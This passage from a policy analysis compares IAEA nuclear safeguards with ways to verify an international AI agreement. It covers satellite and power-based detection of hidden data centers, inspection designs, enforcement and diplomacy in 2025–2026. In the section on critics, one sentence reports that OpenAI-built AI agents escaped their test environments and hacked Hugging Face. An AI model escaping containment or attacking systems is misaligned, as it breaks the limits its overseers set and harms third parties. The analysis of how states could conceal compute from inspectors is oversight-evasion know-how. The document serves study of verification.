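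The broader conclusion means that the agency looked for secret activity and found no sign of it. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let s be the probability, before the search, that a secret site exists, and d the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

remaining probability = s × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − s × d)

An agency that finds no secret sites would publish the same statement whether its search was likely or unlikely to find them. If analysts start with a 10 percent suspicion that a secret site exists, and their search would find 90 percent of such sites, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to about 1 percent. If the search would find only 20 percent of them, the suspicion falls to about 8 percent.

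Nobody can calculate d with any precision for a secret enrichment plant. Even so, the agency inspects declared facilities less often in states that have received its conclusion, so a mistaken conclusion would also weaken the checks on declared material.

### Where the leads come from

Baker found no state in which the agency's routine work was the main reason it began investigating an undeclared nuclear facility. The agency had inspected such facilities in four states. Intelligence tips were the main or only prompt in Syria, North Korea and Iran, while in Iraq, military defeat had given inspectors exceptional powers.

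North Korea comes closest to an exception. The agency's own samples showed that the country's plutonium declaration was false, but the images that pointed to a hidden store of nuclear waste came from American satellites, as Mayhew notes. In Iran, a dissident group publicly revealed two secret facilities in 2002, though some analysts argue that American intelligence had already alerted the agency. Iran declared a third, the enrichment plant at Fordow, in 2009, reportedly after learning that Western governments had discovered it. Those governments announced their discovery shortly afterward.

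Four states are a small sample, and almost all of the evidence comes from countries without an Additional Protocol in force. The agency may do better where it receives the Protocol's wider declarations. Baker reports that the Protocol helped the agency identify past undeclared research in South Korea and Egypt, although these were small experiments that were not part of a weapons program. Baker also finds that, even with the Protocol, there is no independent process for discovering secret sites as thorough as the agency's checks on declared ones.

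Intelligence services have spies, intercepted communications and better satellite images than the agency, and they watch international trade for suspicious purchases. The agency has a right to visit and a reputation for reporting what it finds. A tip from an intelligence service saves effort by narrowing the search to one building, and the agency's visit then provides evidence that other governments can believe.

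### What dependence does to impartiality

No nuclear treaty requires intelligence services to share what they know, so each government decides what to pass on and when. Israel bombed the suspected Syrian reactor in September 2007, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not receive the intelligence about it until April 2008. By then Syria had cleared the site, and inspectors had to look for traces around where the building had stood.

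Tips can also be wrong or dishonest. In March 2003 the agency found that documents the United States had given it about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. To guard against this, the agency treats a tip as a reason to look and then relies on evidence it can check. Baker notes that an accusation based entirely on intelligence would lack credibility, because intelligence services hide their methods and each serves one country.

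This works well when there is physical evidence. In its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA assessed that Turquzabad, Lavisan-Shian and Varamin had been part of an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran could dispute the motives of whoever had supplied the leads, but it still had to explain the uranium particles, and the IAEA found its explanations not technically credible.

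Careful checking doesn't correct a bias in the choice of targets. If intelligence services mostly watch their governments' rivals, inspectors will mostly visit those rivals. In 2012 several member states, including Russia, objected to the IAEA's state-level concept. According to Mayhew, critics challenged the agency's objectivity, and the dispute was still unsettled in 2020. The agency replied that the concept applied to every state. A later IAEA report describes changes to internal procedures to make the agency's plans for different states consistent and non-discriminatory. These procedures govern how analysts use information, but they can't supply tips that governments withhold.

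Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would probably search each other's territory intensively, which might make the problem less severe between them. But if the United States learned of a hidden cluster in a friendly country, it might settle the matter privately or say nothing, and China might do the same for its partners. An agency could depend less on governments' intelligence by buying commercial satellite images of every member state on the same schedule and choosing some of its visits at random, though it would still miss much of what the best-informed governments knew.

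### Particles, heat and power

Some secret nuclear plants are harder to detect from far away than others. Reprocessing plants release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect downwind. But a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on roughly 100 kilowatts in an ordinary industrial building. An AI cluster of 4,000 H100s draws about fifty times as much power and turns nearly all of it into heat. By that measure, many secret data centers should be easier to find than the enrichment plants that worry nuclear inspectors most.

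Nuclear inspectors have an advantage once they reach a site, because a swab can pick up particles of highly enriched uranium that few lawful businesses could explain. Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. A data center's heat and electricity use stop when the operator switches off the chips, and many lawful buildings produce the same signs.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because data centers run and cool their chips constantly. Thermal cameras on satellites could find such buildings. A lack of snow on the roof is a cruder sign, since snow may not settle on a warm surface. But refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges also run day and night. The paper also warns that satellite images are unlikely to tell AI data centers from other data centers, and may not always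 tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

### The smallest site a search can find

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data center must be to escape each detection method. Most of the eight proposals they reviewed include satellite surveillance, but none gives the size below which it fails. The table summarizes their analysis of three sizes. They assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, based on Nvidia's data sheet for its H100 server.

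| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Lawful sites that look or behave alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large plant of water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, by their power use |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | A few small units beside a 12-meter container | Millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone |

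Cooling equipment can reveal the largest sites. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square meters, so a row of tall cooling towers beside a building of that size would be unusual. Cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Smaller data centers use the same chillers and air conditioners as other businesses, so even detailed aerial photographs of this equipment would not distinguish them.

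Electricity records are less conclusive for data centers of every size. A data center uses power steadily day and night, unlike most shops and offices, but so does a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the country, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Grid companies would also have to hand over their records, and they might not do so honestly in a state that was hiding a site.

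The evidence that satellites can find sites above 10 megawatts comes from a program Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four misses are too few to show how well the method works on small sites. A program that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range, or at different sizes for different types of building.

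A search also needs a low rate of false alarms. If a country had 100,000 industrial buildings and a program wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 buildings, even if the program also flagged every large data center. They could rule out many of these with business records and better images, and would need to visit only the buildings that remained suspicious.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if nobody is trying to hide sites, a search can still find most of those with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but its chances fall sharply below that size. If a state conceals its sites, they think a search could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a cluster at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

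How much a hidden site matters depends on the compute limit in the agreement. A site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach the loosest proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP, but only 29 days to reach 10^25 and three days to reach the strictest, 10^24. An agreement with a high limit could therefore tolerate some undiscovered sites, at least until better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous. Enforcing a low limit would require finding clusters far smaller than any that satellites have reliably detected.

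Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that size but doesn't establish the smallest site a search could find. They add that intelligence services may have much better methods than public researchers, but that the effects of concealment are very uncertain. They also acknowledge that their paper considers only technical limits, and that governments might refuse the necessary access long before those limits mattered.

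Concealment would also weaken several methods at once. Baker and colleagues expect data centers with strong security that are underwater or otherwise hidden to be hard to find through visits and images. Sensors that pick up vibration or sound might detect underground equipment, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. A site that generates its own electricity would not appear in the grid's records, but its generators may still be visible. TechSpot describes how Epoch AI used satellite images and public statements to track the gas turbines that xAI installed across a state border to power its Colossus 2 data center.

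The search would be hardest at the beginning of an agreement. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose, they would need to find only the clusters that already existed when it took effect. Information that researchers collect before then would be especially valuable, because operators have less reason to hide a data center while it is still legal.

### Public records and people

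Epoch AI has started a catalog of large data centers that it can confirm from public sources. The catalog covers 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, but because of those limits, the figure is a poor measure of what a government could find. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Even a perfect description of a building may not reveal who uses its chips.

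Krawec's study is the main comparison of the IAEA's methods with what AI inspectors could do. For each of 24 tools the agency uses to evaluate states, Krawec looks for one counterpart for computing hardware and another for model development. Krawec then assesses how technically complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to build it, and whether they could do so within about a year.

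Krawec discusses three tools at length and rates a database of open sources highest. The IAEA's version, the Open Source Information System, searches the web for chosen keywords and adds new items twice a day. Software labels each item by country, facility and stage of nuclear production, and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then confirm or discard the items for their assigned countries, which takes between five minutes and an hour a day.

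A counterpart for AI would collect company announcements, research papers, patents, social media posts and hardware shipping records. Krawec rates its feasibility as high because independent researchers could build it without the consent of any government or company. Voluntary reporting by AI developers gets a medium rating because it depends on their cooperation, and the compulsory hardware inventory gets a low one.

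These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much the tool would find. Krawec accepts that the database would have gaps, and many of the proposed sources cover model releases, which a government running a secret cluster would not announce. To find hidden sites, the database would need more records of land, construction, power and equipment. Its main value would be to give every country access to the same basic evidence, so that the agency could check a tip against evidence that isn't secret.

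Suppliers could also provide information that isn't public. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialized components besides AI chips, and that the companies selling them keep records. An order for network switches, cooling equipment and a large transformer for a building with no declared data center would justify asking what the building is for. The 2015 nuclear deal went further by requiring Iran to get approval for a wide range of nuclear-related purchases abroad. Monitoring purchases would work best for finding AI sites built after an AI agreement began.

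The people who build and maintain a secret site can also reveal it. Smaller sites have weaker physical signs and need fewer people, so there are fewer possible whistleblowers.

### One secret site of five megawatts

Suppose a state declares every data center on its territory except one. The secret site uses five megawatts and holds about 4,000 H100s, which the state bought through distributors before the agreement began. The site could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about a week.

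The state's reports contain no contradictions. Its declared sites hold the listed chips, and their meters match the declared power use, so inspecting these sites would reveal nothing.

The manufacturer's records offer a better chance, because they would show 4,000 chips that went to a distributor and have no recorded owner after that. But if bad paperwork left just one chip in 500 without a known owner, there would be about 40,000 such chips worldwide. The secret chips would be a tenth of them, and their serial numbers wouldn't show which country they were in.

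Overhead images might show around five large air-cooled chillers or a small cooling tower. Clymer's sample contained no data centers in this size range, so no published result shows whether his program would recognize the building. If the state controls the grid company, the company's records might list the building's power connection as one for a cold store.

Suppose, for illustration, that over a year satellite images have a 20 percent chance of leading inspectors to a secret data center, supplier records also have a 20 percent chance, and an insider or an intelligence tip has a 30 percent chance. If the methods work independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45 percent. The search would then have about a 55 percent chance of succeeding, even though each method would probably fail by itself.

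If analysts initially saw a 10 percent chance that a secret site existed, a search that found nothing would lower their estimate to just under 5 percent. If careful concealment cut each method's chance of detecting the site to 5 percent, their estimate would still be almost 9 percent after the search.

Inspectors could do better by visiting many buildings without waiting for a tip. If a country had 3,000 buildings with steady loads of around five megawatts, and each visit took two inspectors half a day, the visits would take 3,000 inspector-days, about a fifth of the days that IAEA inspectors spent in the field worldwide in 2023. This would be expensive but possible in a few countries with many chips. It would also require a complete list of large power users and a broader right of entry than the Additional Protocol gives. The approach would not work for sites of 100 kilowatts, because far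 too many buildings use that much power.

Without such visits, the agency might complete its evaluation and truthfully report that it had found no indication of undeclared chips. Governments could easily take this to mean that there were none. The report would be more useful if it gave the size of the smallest cluster that the search could have found, such as 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the estimated chance of finding one that size. Governments would then know that the search had not ruled out a site with 4,000.

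## Whether states would accept inspection and act on violations

Inspectors can count chips in a declared data center or enter a suspicious warehouse only if governments give them the right. The sixth premise is that governments would do so and would act when inspectors reported a violation. Most countries have accepted nuclear inspection because they got something in return, but governments have been much less reliable in acting against violators.

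### The nuclear bargain and the five exempt states

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and opened their nuclear industries to inspectors. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to civilian nuclear technology, and inspection gives each of them some assurance that its neighbors are keeping the same promise. Members may export nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material will be under safeguards. The five recognized weapon states promised to negotiate toward disarmament, but many other members complain that the five have done little.

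The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspections. Between 1978 and 1989, each brought into force a voluntary-offer agreement, under which it lists civilian facilities it is willing to open and the IAEA selects a few to inspect. The purpose of these inspections was largely commercial, since they can't stop states that already have bombs from making more. Other governments feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and Baker reports that the weapon states eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants, both in the original treaty negotiations and in the later talks on the Additional Protocol.

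The United States and China, which hold most of the world's AI computing, resemble the exempt states in most respects. They already have the technology, they would write much of any agreement, and both are among the five recognized weapon states. But exempting them would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement. The nuclear treaty could exempt five countries because its main aim was to keep others from joining them. An AI agreement would be aimed at the most advanced developers, nearly all of which are American or Chinese. Inspecting everyone else might catch a company that moved its chips abroad to escape the rules, but it would miss the largest training runs. Voluntary offers would hardly help, because a government could open its commercial data centers and withhold the one it used for its largest training runs.

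The United States and China would have to accept a kind of inspection that neither accepts for its nuclear material. Access to technology would give them little reason to agree, because American companies design the leading chips and China is building its own chip industry. Each could instead gain the other's restraint, as the United States and the Soviet Union did from arms control. With countries that import their chips, governments could more closely copy the nuclear bargain of access to technology in return for inspection.

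### What states have accepted before

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, makes the main case that states would accept inspection. For each obstacle that an AI agreement would probably face, Baker looks for a nuclear agreement that faced an equal or greater one but still came into use and worked. The main obstacles are secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal authority and precedent. Baker concludes that preparation could reduce each of them to a level that states have managed before.

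The nuclear record on secrecy is encouraging. Almost every state has told the IAEA where its nuclear energy facilities are, and states let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuges. When American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under the New START treaty, the host side opened the front of the missile but draped the warheads in soft covers. Officials search inspectors' equipment when it arrives, and escorts stay with the inspectors throughout a visit. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA history that reported no known substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970.

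Covers can protect secrets when inspectors only need to count objects, and they would work for counting chips. Inspectors who must establish what the chips are computing need information much closer to the secret. Baker's argument depends on engineers developing inspection methods that protect privacy, and those methods were not ready at the end of 2026. Baker also draws only on nuclear agreements, and biology offers a less encouraging precedent. The American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, as Belfield recalls in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The United States rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. Biology laboratories resemble data centers more than missile bases do, because they combine general-purpose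 equipment with valuable commercial secrets.

The second obstacle is what states would have to spend and give up. The IAEA spent roughly $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker expects the direct cost of inspecting large data centers to be similar or lower. That estimate covers inspectors' work and interruptions to business, but not the benefits a country gives up by obeying the limits. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, argues that the nuclear comparison fails on this point. Most countries lost little they wanted when they renounced nuclear weapons, but limits on AI could deprive them of better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. Doctors, farmers and software developers would press their governments to abandon the limits.

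How far this applies depends on the agreement. A cap on the largest training runs would leave existing models in use, so people would lose only possible future improvements. Better algorithms would require lowering the cap every year, and each reduction would create more opponents. Baker accepts that governments are probably less willing to pay to verify AI than nuclear weapons, because they give AI security a lower priority, but expects this to change if the risks become more pressing.

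For the third obstacle, Baker recommends starting with limited inspections. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, and governments at the time would have considered short-notice inspections an intolerable breach of sovereignty. By the 1970s inspections covered all declared facilities, and in the 1990s the agency began looking for undeclared ones. A limited system for AI could accustom governments and companies to inspectors before broader inspections are proposed.

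If an agreement starts small, its early gaps can last a long time. The drafters of the model safeguards agreement gave inspectors little means of finding secret facilities. Baker cites experts who think the drafters expected intelligence agencies to report such sites and expected most states to find a complete secret fuel cycle too difficult. It took about 25 years and the discovery of Iraq's nuclear program for governments to approve the Additional Protocol. The United States signed its own version in 1998 but did not bring it into force until 2009. Governments could not wait that long to fix gaps in an AI agreement, because better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips needed for a dangerous model.

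Baker recommends giving the agency flexible powers from the beginning. After Iraq, the measures that IAEA members could adopt by majority vote spread quickly, while those that each country had to ratify took years longer and still don't apply everywhere. This is good advice, but it asks legislatures to approve powers whose later use they can't foresee. Legislatures may also make unexpected demands. New START required the two sides to share data from missile flight tests because some senators insisted on it, although the chief American negotiator considered this unnecessary for verification.

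Governments may also want the right to suspend inspections in an emergency. The 1991 START treaty let either side suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let a government keep inspectors out just when it had the strongest reason to begin a forbidden training run.

### Critics of an international agency

Other critics doubt that governments would create such an agency. Soon after OpenAI's proposal, Stewart (June 2023) argued in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and on how to define it. In Stewart's view, nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, while the dangers of nuclear weapons were already well known.

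Later that month, Afina and Lewis (2023) made a similar point in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for Chatham House, a British research institute. They found no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI and worried that the comparison drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing, especially to minorities and people in developing countries. They also argued that IAEA methods wouldn't work because AI is essentially software and doesn't leave measurable traces as nuclear material does. They preferred domestic regulation like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, along with an international body to collect evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

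Belfield replies that the major governments agree to a remarkable degree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models would show how serious the threat was. A finished model is intangible, but training one takes expensive equipment and a great deal of energy.

The second reply is sound for large training runs but much weaker for models that people can already download. The first reply has held up less well. By September 2026 governments had far more evidence than in 2023. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Yet President Trump was still calling fears about AI a "hoax", according to a headline on ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation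 on AI* (2026). Stewart's condition therefore remains unmet, at least in the country with the most chips, and meeting it may take a disaster. Baker attributes the strengthening of nuclear inspections in the 1990s mainly to the shock of Iraq.

The domestic regulators that Afina and Lewis prefer could make AI products safer, and an expert panel could help governments agree on the risks. But neither would tell China or the United States whether the other was keeping a promise to limit training. An agreement between rivals needs some form of verification, whichever institution provides it.

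Watson, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, in 2023, objected that the IAEA model had already failed. Belfield answers that most assessments consider the agency remarkably successful, and even Afina and Lewis call its safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq. CNAS's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023) raised a more practical doubt, calling it "likely a pipe dream" to build a similar institution for AI quickly enough to keep up with the technology.

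Koonin's main political objection is that any agreement would bind democracies with open research, because outsiders could see whether they were complying, while compliance would in practice be optional for authoritarian states. This is a strong argument against an agreement without inspection, but inspection is meant to correct that imbalance. The Soviet Union, also a closed state, refused inspections in the early 1970s because it feared espionage, but accepted them in 1987. Koonin would answer that with AI, inspectors would have nothing to see, since training a model with 70 billion weights on rented computers looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather. That is fair for a model of that size, but a run that takes 32,000 H100s needs about 40 megawatts, so inspectors could at least find the building. Koonin notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, in another Hoover paper, draws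 the opposite conclusion and recommends a US-Chinese détente built on AI arms control.

### Inspection between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles themselves rather than relying on an agency. Their first arms control agreements, in 1972, depended on satellites and other intelligence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, added inspections. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, watched each other destroy the banned weapons, and stationed inspectors around the clock outside one missile plant on each side. In 1991 the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) extended inspection to long-range missiles. These treaties, including New START, set annual quotas of 10 to 28 inspections. Much of the work was counting and measuring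 length. Inspectors visited only declared sites, so each country still relied on satellites and spies to look for secret missiles.

Baker finds only one allegation of a serious secret violation under the three treaties. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2019. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

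Applied to AI, this design would send American inspectors into Chinese data centers and Chinese inspectors into American ones. Neither country would be exempt, and either could respond to a violation by resuming its own training, without first persuading an agency or the Security Council. This threat is credible and doesn't depend on other governments, but carrying it out would end the agreement. The inspectors would also come from the country most interested in stealing the host's secrets, and clusters in third countries would be outside the arrangement unless those countries joined.

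Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities and also accept inspection by the IAEA. Under military rule, both countries ran secret enrichment programs and refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After both returned to civilian government, their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants, and in 1991 the two countries founded a joint agency, ABACC, to keep accounts of their nuclear material. The IAEA inspects under a four-party agreement and draws its own conclusions.

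A US-Chinese version of the inspection arrangement between Argentina and Brazil would give each rival direct knowledge of the other's data centers, and outside inspectors would give other countries a reason to believe the results. It would be harder to set up, because Argentina and Brazil had begun to trust each other before they opened their nuclear plants to each other. Neither had nuclear weapons, and their rivalry was already fading.

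Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test new models, then share their methods, and then agree on standards through international summits. The agency would then monitor compliance, at first by comparing companies' published policies with their conduct. Data center inspections would come last and cover only the largest clusters, where inspectors might check randomly chosen chips for tampering. Belfield points out that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came more than a decade after the IAEA was founded.

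A second agreement, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to accept inspection. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports. Belfield argues that chips suit this purpose because they become outdated quickly, so a country can't stockpile enough to do without its suppliers for long.

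This would be an effective incentive for countries that import their chips, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Belfield concedes that they might resent the hierarchy, and that restrictions encourage smuggling and the development of rival suppliers. The proposal would have much less effect on China, one of the two countries whose restraint matters most. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, because of general antagonism between China and the United States, Chinese objections to American export controls, and fears of Chinese spying.

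| Design | Who inspects | Who is exempt | Main difficulty for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA safeguards | International staff | The five weapon states, apart from sites they offer | The leading AI powers would expect exemption |
| INF and START | Each rival inspects the other | Neither rival | Espionage; ends when relations break down |
| ABACC with the IAEA | Each neighbor inspects the other, with an outside check | Neither neighbor | Needs trust that the United States and China lack |
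| Belfield's agency | International staff, at a late stage | Countries that don't join, probably including China | Leverage works mainly on chip importers |

For an agreement between the United States and China, mutual inspection with an outside check looks most promising, because it treats both countries equally and lets each rely on its own inspectors. But it would not settle what happens when inspectors find a violation.

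### After a finding of non-compliance

When IAEA inspectors conclude that a state has broken its agreement, they report to the Director General, who takes the matter to the 35 governments on the Board of Governors. The Board can cut off the agency's technical help, suspend the state's membership privileges, ask for the return of material and equipment, and call on the state to correct the violation. Baker doubts that these penalties would deter a government that wanted a bomb. The Board can also report the case to the UN Security Council without proof of a weapons program, but it has tended to do so only when there was fairly clear evidence of serious violations.

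Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and each of its five permanent members can veto them. In 2021 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs a system similar to nuclear safeguards, suspended some of Syria's rights after finding that Syria had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. But according to Wasil, stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. The United States and China both have a veto, so either could block sanctions against itself or its partners for breaking an AI agreement.

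North Korea shows how slow enforcement can be even when the inspectors are right. After the Board reported the country to the Council in 1993, the Council only asked it to reconsider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The following year the United States negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. The Board reported the country again in February 2003, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

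Inspectors detected North Korea's false declaration within months of receiving it. The longer delay was in enforcement, as governments took more than three and a half years to impose broad sanctions after the second report. A large data center could complete a forbidden training run within a month.

### Iran since June 2025

In Iran's case, governments at first largely followed the intended procedure. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions, and negotiations led to the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran limited its enrichment and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. In 2018 the United States withdrew and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. The next year Iran began to exceed them. Wasil takes the episode as evidence that such agreements depend on political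 leadership in the major powers.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board voted by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left.

The agency estimated that when the attack began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This material contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors knew fairly precisely how much of it Iran had and where it was before the war, but could not verify either afterward. They later returned to some undamaged facilities, but by the end of 2025 Iran had not admitted them to the three bombed sites.

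Britain, France and Germany responded with a procedure called snapback. The diplomats who drafted the 2015 deal had foreseen that a veto might protect Iran, so they agreed that if a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but could not veto the sanctions' return. The three governments complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognize them.

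Snapback is worth copying in an AI agreement because it makes penalties automatic. Chip-making countries could promise in advance to stop chip deliveries to any state that refused an inspection, unless the agreement's members voted otherwise. But governments would still have to apply the penalty, and a ban on deliveries would do little to a country that makes its own chips.

In November 2025 the Board demanded an account of the enriched uranium, and Iran responded by ending its September arrangement with the agency for resuming inspections. A year later the dispute continued, and Iran was still keeping inspectors out of one of its enrichment plants.

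Brundage, who supports an IAEA for AI, argues from the Iranian case that inspection would not be enough to prevent similar crises. Hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet Iran was still bombed. Inspectors can establish facts that all sides accept, but they can't tell governments what to do about a state that rejects the rules or a danger that the rules don't cover.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem, in which the final details are the hardest to verify. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment but not whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, a question on which the United States and Israel apparently disagreed. In AI, inspectors might track the ten largest data centers and still not know whether a company had turned off an important safety feature because it slowed automated research.

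Governments may also have much less time for diplomacy with AI. The 2015 deal was designed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that governments would have time to respond to a violation. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours, minutes or seconds, though others might take months, and that nobody yet knows which kind matters most. He suggests trustworthy AI auditors might help inspectors keep up.

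Inspection and enforcement depend on each other. Brundage thinks the Iran crisis might not have happened if the 2015 nuclear deal had survived. That deal combined inspections with limits that gave governments time to react to a violation. An AI agreement would need the same combination. Limits on how many chips could be housed together, or on the speed of the connections between them, would delay a violator after inspectors reported a breach. But these limits would not stop a major power from leaving the agreement, as the United States left the Iran deal.

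### Where diplomacy stood at the end of 2026

In the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But none of the main AI initiatives of that autumn, as announced, gave anyone a right to inspect data centers.

On 23 September, France convened the first Security Council meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, came closest to proposing safeguards when he asked for systems that would let states evaluate the most advanced models and verify each other's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards and quick reporting of incidents. Yoshua Bengio, a scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific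 panel on AI, also wanted a shared reporting system.

Governments differed widely on how to govern AI when the UN Security Council discussed it. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that the French foreign minister urged countries to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and create a global mechanism to govern AI. Russia's representative said each state should decide on its own controls. China's ambassador called for international solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to pause and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

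Kratsios had told the Council a year earlier that the United States totally rejected international control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated the position at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The day before the Council meeting, Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the General Assembly, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The United States is unlikely to join an agency like the IAEA while this policy lasts, but a direct agreement with China would be easier to reconcile with the policy.

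After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said AI should always remain under human control, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). An incident channel helps two governments avoid misunderstanding an accident, but neither can use it to check what the other reports. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not begin inspecting each other's missiles until 25 years later.

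Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

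Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such oversight could include visits to data centers, but governments would have to agree to them. The twenty countries and the European Union that had already asked the UN for a watchdog would probably be the most willing, but the United States and China are not among them.

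The outsiders who see advanced AI most closely work under contracts with the companies that develop it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

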